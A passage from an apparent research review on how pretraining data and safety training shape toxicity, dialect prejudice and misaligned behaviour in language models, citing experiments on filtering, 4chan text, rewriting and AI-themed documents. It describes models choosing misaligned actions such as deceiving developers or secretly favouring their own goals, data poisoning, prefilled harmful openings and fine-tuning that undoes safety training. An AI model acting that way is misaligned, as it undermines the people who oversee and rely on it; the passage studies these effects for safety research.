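Controlled experiments can also mislead. Training is partly random, so two runs on the same text produce slightly different models. Removing hostile documents also makes the corpus smaller, which can change a model regardless of what the documents contain. Researchers can account for both effects by repeating each run and by training a comparison model on a corpus with the same number of harmless documents removed. They often do neither, because pretraining is expensive.

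The experiments so far have mostly varied toxic text or text about AI rather than dehumanizing rhetoric about people, so they provide only indirect evidence on whether such rhetoric in pretraining data returns unprompted in AI assistants.

### Filtering out toxic text

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, on C4. They then trained three more on versions of C4 from which they had dropped every document that Perspective scored above a certain threshold. They tested the models with the empty-prompt method of Gehman and colleagues, which counts how often at least one of 25 snippets is toxic:

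| Highest score allowed | Documents kept | Chance of a toxic snippet in 25 | Implied rate per snippet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 16% | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 4% | 0.2% |

Removing toxic text from the pretraining data made base models clearly less likely to write it unprompted, and human raters also judged the filtered models less toxic. But a model trained after 78% of the documents had been removed still produced some toxic snippets.

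Filtering also made the models worse at predicting text. With the strictest filter, the probability the model typically gave the correct next token fell by about 16% in the least toxic documents and about 59% in the most toxic ones. Overall, this model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size.

The damage was greater for text about minorities. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans suffered most, although the unfiltered model had predicted it best. Performance also fell more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in White-aligned English. Perspective tends to overrate the toxicity of harmless text about minorities, which probably explains part of this. Of the strictest model's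 outputs that Perspective scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". Raters judged most of the high-scoring outputs from heavily detoxified models to be harmless.

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, tested whether filtering makes a model more or less prejudiced, which the results above don't show. They used small models similar to BERT and a corpus of only 100 million words. Much of the corpus was speech to children, children's books and subtitles, but 3.39% of its sentences were toxic or hateful. They measured prejudice by how often a model preferred a stereotypical sentence about a social group to one that contradicted the stereotype.

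Dropping the toxic sentences reduced this bias significantly. Dropping the same number of harmless sentences hurt the model's general performance as much but reduced the bias less, so the toxic content itself must have contributed to the bias. This experiment is the most relevant to the question about contempt for people. However, its models fill in blanks instead of holding conversations and had no post-training, and preferring a stereotype is not the same as treating someone as less than human.

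### Adding text from 4chan

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that removing toxic text from pretraining data can backfire after post-training, even if it makes the base model less toxic. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racist and sexist abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, and they trained each version twice. They kept the amount of C4 text constant, so the corpus grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens as the 4chan share rose.

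Li and colleagues first examined how well the models represented toxicity internally. They fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier, to each of Olmo-1B's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Each probe classified sentences as toxic or harmless using only the head's activations. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained with none. But the 4chan-trained model had more heads with especially high accuracy, which matters because steering works best on the heads that separate toxic from harmless text most clearly.

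They then gave the models several kinds of treatment and had them continue 3,000 prompts from each of two datasets. One was *RealToxicityPrompts*, and the other was ToxiGen, which contains harmless and hostile statements about 13 groups, including disabled people. Perspective scored the continuations from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more toxic:

| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
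|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example dialogues | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the model without 4chan text before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. The advantage was small for fine-tuning but large for preference training, which taught the model to favor the better of two replies. The benefit peaked at 10% 4chan text for steering and at 10% to 15% for preference training. Above those levels, toxicity rose again but stayed below that of the model without 4chan text.

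The strong-steering scores make the 4chan model look better than it was, because strong steering damaged its ability to predict ordinary text more than the other model's. Weak steering gives a fairer comparison because it left both models about equally good at predicting text. With weak steering, the 4chan model still scored 16.3 on ToxiGen, compared with 36.3 for the other model.

The 4chan model was also trained on more text, and the experiment had no comparison model trained on the same amount of extra harmless text. The extra training could have helped a little, though it doesn't obviously explain why toxicity in particular became easier to suppress. An earlier paper, *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022), also concluded that toxic text can help reduce toxic output.

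The experiment is weak evidence about released assistants, because developers train those on far more text and do much more post-training. The tests also didn't measure unprompted behavior, because many of the prompts were hostile.

### Why removing bad text can make it harder to suppress

Li and colleagues explain their result by the way models store concepts. A model represents many concepts as directions in its activations, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

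$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} \, |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here each *v* is the direction of a concept, scaled to length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that the concept's direction doesn't overlap with any other concept's, and 1 means that it is the same as another concept's.

Suppose the directions for toxicity and medicine have an overlap of 0.8. Steering the model 5 units away from toxicity also moves it 4 units away from medicine, so its medical answers will probably get worse. With an overlap of 0.2, the same steering moves it only 1 unit away from medicine. Developers can therefore steer much harder against a concept with low entanglement.

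To test whether rare concepts are more entangled, Li and colleagues trained a toy model with four dimensions on 12 repeating patterns. Even if the patterns' directions were spread as evenly as possible, their entanglement would average at least 0.43. The measured value was about 0.8 for common patterns and higher for patterns that were rare in the training data. When the rare patterns became more frequent, their entanglement fell sharply. By analogy, removing most toxic text may leave a model with a concept of toxicity so entangled with other concepts that it is hard to suppress without damaging them.

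The 2021 filtering experiment by Welbl and colleagues fits this explanation. Their toxicity detector had an F1 score of 0.73 when built on the activations of the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, compared with 0.78 for the model trained on unfiltered data.

The explanation fits steering best, because steering acts directly on a concept's direction. It's less clear why it should apply to preference training, which adjusts the whole model. A simpler possibility is that a model that can already recognize a kind of text learns more easily to avoid it.

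Either explanation could apply to burden framing. If a corpus contained few passages that present dependent people as better off dead, a model might not separate that idea clearly from ordinary discussion of the cost of care. Safety training might then fail to remove the framing, or make the model avoid questions about nursing-home fees. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Rewriting harmful text

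A developer can also rewrite a hostile document to keep its information but change how it is presented. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, had Gemini Pro 1.5 rewrite 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan's politics board. The average Perspective score fell from 0.19 to 0.13, slightly below the 0.14 of conversations that Gemini had invented. After fine-tuning on the rewritten messages, a smaller model answered 92% of quiz questions about facts from the originals. This shows that the rewriting preserved information, but fine-tuning on the rewritten messages is a much weaker test than pretraining on them.

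Trhlik and colleagues pretrained a model on text in which Llama 3.3 had rewritten the toxic sentences. This reduced stereotyping only slightly, far less than deleting the sentences did. They suggest that Llama may have introduced biases of its own. A polite rewrite may also preserve the prejudice. For example, software could turn "These leeches are bleeding us dry" into "These residents place a heavy cost on taxpayers", which would lower the toxicity score but still present the people as a burden.

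Rewriting seems to work better when it also explains what is wrong with the original. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite harmful web pages as lessons, conversations and other explanatory text. One page displayed a postcard of a lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains the racism behind it.

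Maini and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures, gave them all safety training and then fine-tuned them on math problems. Finally, they measured how often the models complied with harmful requests:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Safest documents plus rewritten harmful ones | 33.6% |
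| The same plus dialogues refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Right after safety training, all the models had low rates of compliance with harmful requests. Fine-tuning on harmless math problems then nearly quadrupled the rate for the model pretrained on ordinary web text, which suggests that safety training had suppressed the behavior without removing it. The rate barely rose in models whose pretraining had included the full set of safety measures.

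*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same kinds of text but varied when the models were first trained on it. The least safe base model was trained only on safe documents throughout. With ordinary sampling, the safest base models were trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining and then received the rewritten documents and refusals. The earlier a model received this material, the better a linear probe could use its activations to separate harmful from harmless text, which is broadly consistent with the entanglement explanation.

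The 2021 study, which found that filtering makes models less toxic, counted toxic text that models wrote without a request, while the later two studies counted harmful responses to harmful prompts. The results seem to conflict but could both be true, because a model trained on little abuse could be less likely to produce it unprompted and also worse at recognizing a request that it should refuse. The 2021 measure is more relevant to unprompted dehumanization, but it has been applied only to base models, not to assistants.

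### Changing what models read about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the most thorough of these experiments. They wanted to know whether stories and articles about dangerous AI make models more likely to behave dangerously. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI:

- The unfiltered model read ordinary web text, including whatever it said about AI.
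- For the filtered model, they removed documents about AI, including fiction about hostile machines such as HAL 9000. This took out about 9% of the corpus.
- Two other models read the unfiltered corpus plus about 1% of synthetic documents. In one model's documents, AI systems made harmful choices such as deceiving their developers. In the other's, they considered such choices and rejected them.

Each question in the test described a situation an AI might face and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning that it went against the AI's developers or users. In one question, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. Tice and colleagues held back another 1,503, based on a textbook, to see whether any effect would carry over to situations the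 documents hadn't covered.

All the models then had the same post-training, with about 2.15 million example conversations followed by preference training. The last column shows how often they chose the misaligned action on the covered questions after being told that they were "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant":

| Text about AI | Base model, covered questions | Base model, held-back questions | After post-training, covered questions |
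|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding examples of good behavior had by far the largest effect, and it worked better than removing the bad examples. The effect also appeared on the held-out questions and persisted after post-training.

The evidence that text about misaligned AI makes models more misaligned is less consistent. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% could mean that the model's predictions of what an AI would do had become closer to random, not that they had come to favor the misaligned action. The rate did not rise on the held-back questions. After post-training, the model trained on extra text about misaligned AI chose the misaligned action 21% of the time, compared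 with 34% for the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure made the bad behavior easier to target in post-training, as in the 4chan experiment.

### Text that survived post-training

Tice and colleagues got a different result from two more models, which were trained on the synthetic misaligned-AI documents only near the end of pretraining. For one model, the documents appeared in the last 50 billion tokens, and for the other, they made up half of an extra billion tokens of training. As base models, they chose the misaligned action 67% and 74% of the time, well above chance. After post-training, they still chose it 42% and 43% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

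These models were trained on only about a tenth as much misaligned-AI text as the model that received it throughout, so the timing of that text seems to have mattered more than the amount. Tice and colleagues don't have a clear explanation for this. They also trained only one model for each condition, so repeating the runs could change some of the numbers.

This is evidence that the effects of harmful content planted in pretraining can survive ordinary post-training. When Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned their post-trained models on harmless Python code and multiple-choice questions, the rates of misaligned choices stayed roughly the same. By contrast, math fine-tuning in the study by Maini and colleagues undid much of the safety training. The difference may arise because refusals of harmful requests are easier to disrupt than the choices Tice and colleagues measured.

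These experiments are limited evidence about dehumanizing rhetoric, partly because they used a large amount of synthetic text concentrated on the test questions. In most of them, synthetic text made up about 1% of the training text, with nearly 2,800 documents written for each test question. That share is about 20 times Nikolaev and Mattheis's lower bound for extremist or hateful documents in Dolma, and those documents cover many subjects. Much less text may be enough to affect a model, since Tice and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Souly and others which found that poisoning attacks need a nearly constant number of documents regardless of corpus size. But such attacks use text designed to produce a specific effect, unlike old pamphlets and forum posts.

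The effects also seem fairly narrow. Tice and colleagues gave their models a personality test that included questions about psychopathy, such as whether it would be acceptable to destroy a rival's business in revenge. Post-training removed most of the differences between the models on these traits. The researchers also added public-domain novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind AI companion, but these reduced misaligned choices much less than documents about the specific situations in the test did. If that holds for contempt, general stories about kindness might do little to prevent burden framing in answers about elder care.

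The experiment also bears on the theory that Gemini's abusive message came from science fiction. Removing text about AI, including fiction about hostile machines, reduced misaligned choices by 14 points in the base model and 6 after post-training. This suggests that pretraining text about AI can affect the character a model plays as an assistant. But choosing between two options is very different from writing "please die" to a student, and the filter removed so much other text about AI that removing the fiction may not have caused the reduction.

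### The missing experiment on dehumanizing rhetoric

No published experiment appears to have varied the amount of dehumanizing rhetoric about people in a pretraining corpus and then tested the resulting assistants. Engelmann and colleagues collected labeled paragraphs that could supply some of the text for such an experiment, but they used the paragraphs to train detectors.

*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) has one of the closest designs. It continues the pretraining of a small model using a dataset of hateful statements about social groups, and uses the same dataset to test a method of detoxifying text. The method covers hate about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and the evaluation also includes disability. This tests whether detoxification carries over to a group it didn't cover, which would matter for burden framing because so much of it targets disabled people. But the study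 is about toxicity, not dehumanization, and its prompts come from ToxiGen, so it doesn't test what a model says unprompted.

Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021), in *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, found that fine-tuning on news sources could quickly shift a model's stereotypes about social groups. Their result makes it plausible that a modest amount of text could change how a model describes old or disabled people, but it doesn't show that the change would survive safety training.

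A suitable experiment could start with one base model and continue its pretraining on four sets of documents of equal length:

| Added text | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Essays arguing that disabled and old people are a burden | Whether the rhetoric has an effect |
| The same essays, each following a critical introduction | Whether condemnation changes that effect |
| Neutral articles about disability, ageing and the cost of care | Whether the subject alone has an effect |
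| Random web pages | Whether extra training alone has an effect |

Researchers would then give all four models the same post-training and ask them thousands of ordinary questions about pensions, benefits and care homes. If burden framing appeared more often in the first model's answers than in the third's, the difference would come from the rhetoric and not just the subject.

The cost would be manageable. Tice and colleagues estimate that training one of their models from scratch costs about $35,000, and continuing from an existing base model would cost much less. Detecting a rare effect would be harder, because the models could differ greatly in how likely they are to use burden framing even if none of them used it in 10,000 answers. The researchers would need importance sampling as well as direct counts, and several training runs to be sure that any difference wasn't due to chance.

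## Comparing models before and after safety training

Pretraining affects how likely a model is to write hostile text, but the public mostly uses models that have also had safety training. Most comparisons of models before and after that training find that hostile output becomes much rarer, while much of what produced it stays in the model. The comparisons cover toxicity, racial prejudice and harmful requests, but none measures burden framing.

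### Suppression and erasure

A model gives every possible next token a score, *z*, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the text so far is "Since the stroke, Dad has been a" and only three words can follow. In this invented example, safety training lowers the score of "burden" by 10 and leaves the others alone:

| Next word | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
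|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fighter" | 5 | 66.5% | 5 | 73.1% |
| "worry" | 4 | 24.5% | 4 | 26.9% |
| "burden" | 3 | 9.0% | −7 | 0.00045% |

The odds of "burden" fall by a factor of *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. They can't reach zero, because *e* raised to any finite power is positive. A developer can have the software discard very unlikely tokens, but that changes what users see and not what the model has learned.

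If safety training had erased the association, nothing in the model would link a disabled father to being a burden. A phrase's probability alone can't show this, because softmax gives even an unlearned phrase some probability. Researchers have to look inside the model or test how easily the old behavior comes back.

### Toxic vectors in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked inside GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. For each token, GPT-2 carries an internal state of 1,024 numbers through 24 layers. Each layer contains 4,096 pairs of vectors, called keys and values, and adds this sum to the state *x*:

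$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The key *k* determines how strongly a pair activates, and the value *v* is what the pair adds. The function σ turns negative numbers into roughly zero, so a pair adds almost nothing when its key and the state point in opposite directions. Each value vector makes some words more likely and others less.

To find the vectors that promote toxic words, the researchers trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments labeled toxic or harmless, then searched for value vectors that pointed the same way as the probe. One of these vectors promoted "filthy", "feces" and "apes", and another promoted "garbage" and "trash". These words for disgust, animals and waste are the closest the study comes to dehumanizing language, but a list of words doesn't show whether the model would apply them to people.

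The team then trained GPT-2 to prefer harmless continuations of Wikipedia text over toxic ones, using direct preference optimization (DPO). On 1,199 prompts chosen to elicit extremely toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. But the toxic vectors barely changed, with a cosine similarity to their old versions above 0.99. Instead, small changes across earlier layers shifted the model's internal state so that it activated those vectors less.

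Suppose, for example, that a toxic vector's key is (3, 1) and the state is (1, 0.5). Their dot product is 3.5, so the layer adds the toxic vector at about 3.5 times its normal size. If training shifts the state to (−0.5, 0.5), the dot product is −1 and the layer adds almost nothing. The toxic vector is still in the model, and a different state could activate it again.

Lee and colleagues confirmed this by making a few of the toxic vectors easier to activate, which returned the score to 0.458 without new training. This is stronger evidence than the cosine similarities, because any light training leaves most of a model's parameters close to their old values.

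In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later confirmed that the changes are small but disputed which ones reduce toxicity. They repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They calculated that changing the activations of only the 256 most toxic pairs, as training had, would produce just 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. The rest came from slight shifts across all the pairs. Slightly more than half shifted away from toxicity and the others toward it, and the small net effect added up over the layers.

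The toxic material therefore survives preference training, and deleting a few vectors wouldn't remove it. Both studies used one short round of training with a built-in penalty for moving far from the original model. Developers train released assistants much more heavily, which could change the model more. Both studies also used prompts designed to provoke toxicity, so neither shows what a model would write in an ordinary conversation.

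### Dialect and hostile associations

A model can describe a group favorably and still remain prejudiced against it. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the matched-guise test from sociolinguistics, in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects or languages. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard English. One version might begin "I be so happy when I wake up" and the other "I am so happy when I wake up". They then asked the model what a person who says this tends to be like, without mentioning race.

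For each adjective *x*, the score compares its probability after the two versions, averaged over all *n* pairs:

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(x \mid \text{African American English}_i)}{p(x \mid \text{standard English}_i)}$$

If "lazy" had a probability of 0.6% after one tweet and 0.3% after its translation, that pair would contribute log 2, or 0.69. A positive average means the model associates the adjective with the dialect. The researchers also ran the test on unpaired tweets with different meanings and got similar results.

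The researchers compared these covert associations with the overt ones that models produced when prompts named African Americans. GPT-4's strongest overt associations were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant", while its strongest covert ones were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the models, the covert associations were more negative than any that psychologists had recorded among Americans since 1933.

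To examine the effect of human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had none, with its successor GPT-3.5. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the adjectives and their average favorability on a scale from −2 to 2:

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Race named | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
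| Favorability | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Dialect only | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| Favorability | −1.15 | −1.03 |

(The journal article prints −0.22 without the minus sign, but the negative value fits its significance test better.)

The overt associations were far more favorable in GPT-3.5 than in GPT-3, while the covert ones showed no significant change. However, GPT-3.5 is a successor to GPT-3, not the same model with feedback training added, so other differences between them could have contributed. The comparison also used only nine prompts, so it could have missed a modest change in the covert associations.

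These associations affected simulated decisions. The models were told that a defendant had committed murder and were shown only a statement by that person. They chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases when the statement was in African American English and in 22.8% when it was in standard English.

"Dirty" comes close to the moral disgust in Mendelsohn and colleagues' framework. The other adjectives are insulting but describe a human being, so they are evidence of prejudice rather than dehumanization.

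### Tests on newer models

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) made a comparison that wasn't possible with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. They measured associations in the base models Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B before and after giving them preference training themselves. Three training methods left Llama's overall pattern of covert associations much the same, while the overt associations changed more. Fine-tuning on example dialogues before preference training made the associations harder to change.

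In the pattern that persisted, Llama 3 associated both very bad and very good traits with African American English, and neutral traits with standard English. The safety training examples were about being helpful and harmless in general, so they gave little reason for these associations to change.

Tests of assistants from 2024 and later still find a preference for standard English. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three post-trained models, including DeepSeek-V3, rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. All three tended to rate the standard English version higher on good traits and lower on bad ones, and the gap usually grew when they were given both versions together. The differences were largest for traits such as "articulation" and "unsophistication", which describe a tweet's style as much as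 its author's character.

This study disputes Hofmann and colleagues' claim that models' prejudice becomes less visible when the subject is explicit. Stating which dialect a tweet was in often made the ratings more unequal. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that naming speakers as dialect users increased the bias. The results may be compatible, because Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group and the later studies named a way of speaking. Developers have worked hard to stop assistants from insulting African Americans, but have probably done much less to prevent insults to speakers of Bavarian.

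Dialect also affects simpler judgments. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six models gave 13% to 48% of posts a different sentiment label depending on the dialect, after excluding posts whose labels changed under translation alone. A wrong label might reflect poor understanding rather than contempt.

Some of the bias may come from post-training. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that reward models, which score replies during reinforcement learning, often rate standard English above African American Language. An association found in an assistant therefore didn't necessarily come from pretraining.

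### When training doesn't recognize the subject

Safety training can reduce one measure of prejudice while increasing another. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. Their explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver". Their implicit prompts asked it to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver":

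| Share of biased responses | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit prompts | 64.1% | 91.4% |

The increase may have occurred because the model took "black" and "white" as colors rather than races. When the prompts specified colors, the post-trained model's rate was almost the same, at 93.6%. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the rate was 38.5%, below the 50% that random matching would produce. In a smaller Llama model, the researchers found that post-training had made "black" and "white" less likely to activate the concept of race. When they inserted that concept, the bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

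The experiment suggests that safety training works best when a model recognizes a sensitive subject, a narrower conclusion than its headline result. This matters for burden framing because a question about splitting nursing-home fees looks like one about money, so it might not activate whatever the model has learned about respecting disabled people.

*Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Across seven models, the refusal rate was 8.7% for fill-in-the-blank prompts that linked a caste with words such as "polluted", but only 1.0% for prompts with words such as "pure". When the models answered, they almost always chose the stereotypical caste.

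Ideas of purity and pollution are close to the disgust found in dehumanizing language. But one prompt asked which person "was considered pure and sacred", and "Brahmin" is an accurate answer about how Indian society has ranked castes, so it is clearer evidence of knowledge about a prejudice than of the prejudice itself. The claim that training merely redirects bias also fits only some of the results. It predicts more bias in sentence completions than in answers to direct questions, but GPT-5.4-mini chose the stereotype in 57% of completions and in every answer to direct questions about who should get a role or resource. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells AI security, and they tested no base models.

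### The opening words of a reply

Much of safety training's effect on harmful requests falls on the first few tokens of the reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the base and safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. At each position in the answer, they measured how far the two versions disagreed about the next token:

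$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_i p_i^{\text{trained}} \log \frac{p_i^{\text{trained}}}{p_i^{\text{base}}}$$

Suppose the trained version opens with a refusal 96% of the time and the base version does so 10% of the time. If there are only two possible openings, the disagreement is about 2.0. If the two versions later assign 60% and 58% probability to the same word, the disagreement there is only about 0.001. Qi and colleagues found this kind of pattern in both models, with large differences over the first few tokens and much smaller ones after that.

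The rest of a reply tends to follow from its opening. The safety-trained Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to the harmful requests. The base version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, but when the researchers started its reply with a refusal, the rate was between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the refusal's wording. It had already learned from pretraining how refusals continue. The trained models were also much more likely to produce harmful text after a harmful opening.

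Qi and colleagues attribute this to a scarcity of training examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. People who write example answers rarely include such reversals. During reinforcement learning, a model that refuses immediately almost never produces the later text that would be penalized, so it gets little practice at recovering from a harmful start.

The result makes it more plausible that Gemini's message came from an unlucky opening, because safety training might have had little influence on the words that followed. But the study tested refusals of harmful requests in two small models from 2023 and 2024, and a homework question doesn't call for a refusal. The study doesn't show whether an assistant's kindness in ordinary conversation is equally shallow.

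A model's internal states may still indicate that a reply has gone wrong. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined these states at successive points in harmful replies and reported that the signal of harm became clearer as the reply went on, especially when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn. The weakness would then be in how the model responds to this signal, which further training could improve.

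### Drifting back under further training

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call a model elastic if a little further training can return it to its pretrained behavior. They compare the model to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches a stiff spring less than a loose one, and a larger dataset acts like a stiffer spring:

$$F \propto |D_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\text{KL}}$$

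Here |*D*| is the size of a dataset, and Δ*D*<sub>KL</sub> is the distance that further training moves the model from that dataset's patterns. For example, with 10 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 10 billion of post-training data, the formula implies that a small amount of further training moves the model about 1,000 times as far from the post-training patterns as from the pretraining patterns.

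The derivation treats training as compressing several datasets together, so it ignores the order in which a model is trained on them. Its exact ratios are unlikely to hold for real assistants. But Ji and colleagues report the predicted pattern in their experiments. Performance fell quickly under further training, then leveled off near the pretrained state. The effect was stronger in larger models and those with more pretraining data.

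The pretraining experiments give mixed support. Fine-tuning on harmless data undid much of the safety training in Maini and colleagues' models but barely changed the choices made by the models in *Alignment Pretraining*.

A complete return to pretrained behavior would remove the restraint that safety training added, but the model still wouldn't constantly dehumanize people, because dehumanizing text is a small share of any general corpus. Elasticity applies only when someone trains a model further, as a business might when adapting one for customer service, so it can't explain a hostile reply from a model whose parameters haven't changed.

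### Training that suppresses more

Newer methods can extend the effect of safety training well past the opening words of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tests preference training in stages. Across three models, the staged training suppressed unsafe replies about three times as much in total as ordinary DPO. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where ordinary training usually has little effect, the average suppression was 2.7 times as strong. Qi and colleagues also made models more robust by training them on replies that begin unsafely and then turn to a refusal.

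Changing activations while a model runs can also reduce toxicity. Yang and colleagues used their analysis to shift many of Mistral-7B's activations away from toxicity, which lowered its toxicity score from 0.507 to 0.098, compared with 0.191 after DPO. The shift also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text.

The best recent evidence that associations can weaken comes from models that write out their reasoning before answering. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 15 stereotypes, including ones about age, disability and mental illness. The models matched words with social groups, and a score of 1 meant that every match followed the stereotype, while 0 meant no bias:

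| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The GPT comparison is between two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, while the Claude comparison is between Opus 4.1 with reasoning turned on and off. Reasoning doesn't change a model's parameters, so Claude still had the associations but relied on them less. The small changes for Gemini and Llama were not statistically significant.

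Training directly against dialect bias has had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give both dialect versions of a tweet the same scores. The training narrowed the average gap for some traits but widened it for others, including intelligence when the model compared the two versions side by side.

Output filters check a finished reply before the user sees it. They could stop a message like Gemini's regardless of what the model had learned, but polite language that frames people as burdens would probably get past them, as it would past corpus filters. Unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. A low rate of bad replies wouldn't prove that it had succeeded. Researchers would have to show that the material didn't quickly return under new prompts or after a little further training.

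### Knowledge, associations and speech

The studies of GPT-2 and its successors are the clearest evidence that, after preference training, models still have the knowledge they need to write toxic text. Qi and colleagues' results suggest the same is true for harmful instructions. An assistant needs some of this knowledge to explain the phrase "useless eaters" or recognize abuse.

The dialect studies show that attitude-like associations can also persist. Learning that racism exists wouldn't require a model to rate a speaker as lazier because of their grammar. Barnhart and colleagues provide the best evidence that these associations predate preference training, because they measured the same models before and after it. The word-matching studies are weaker evidence of attitude-like associations, since a model can complete a stereotype from having learned that the stereotype exists.

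None of these studies shows that models have a persistent tendency to dehumanize people unprompted. The studies used hostile prompts, harmful requests or tests that asked for a judgment. Feedback training made models' open statements about African Americans much more favorable where researchers measured them. Associations that remain after training could still cause harm without hostile language. An assistant that associated disability with waste might never call anyone a burden but still rank a disabled applicant lower when a charity asked it who should receive a grant.

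## Experiments on the characters a model can play

Safety training leaves much of a model's hostile material in place, so something must determine when it appears in the model's replies. One answer is that a language model plays characters, and its replies depend on which one it is playing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out this view for Anthropic, the company behind Claude, in *The Persona Selection Model*, and credit the general idea to earlier writers.

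In their account, a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, during pretraining because predicting text often requires it. In one example, Claude's base model continues a story in which Linda asks David, a former colleague, for a job reference. David wants the same job, so he writes her a lukewarm one. Post-training then selects and refines a single character, the Assistant, which users mostly interact with.

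In the strictest version of the account, each training example is evidence about who is speaking, and Bayes' rule gives the effect:

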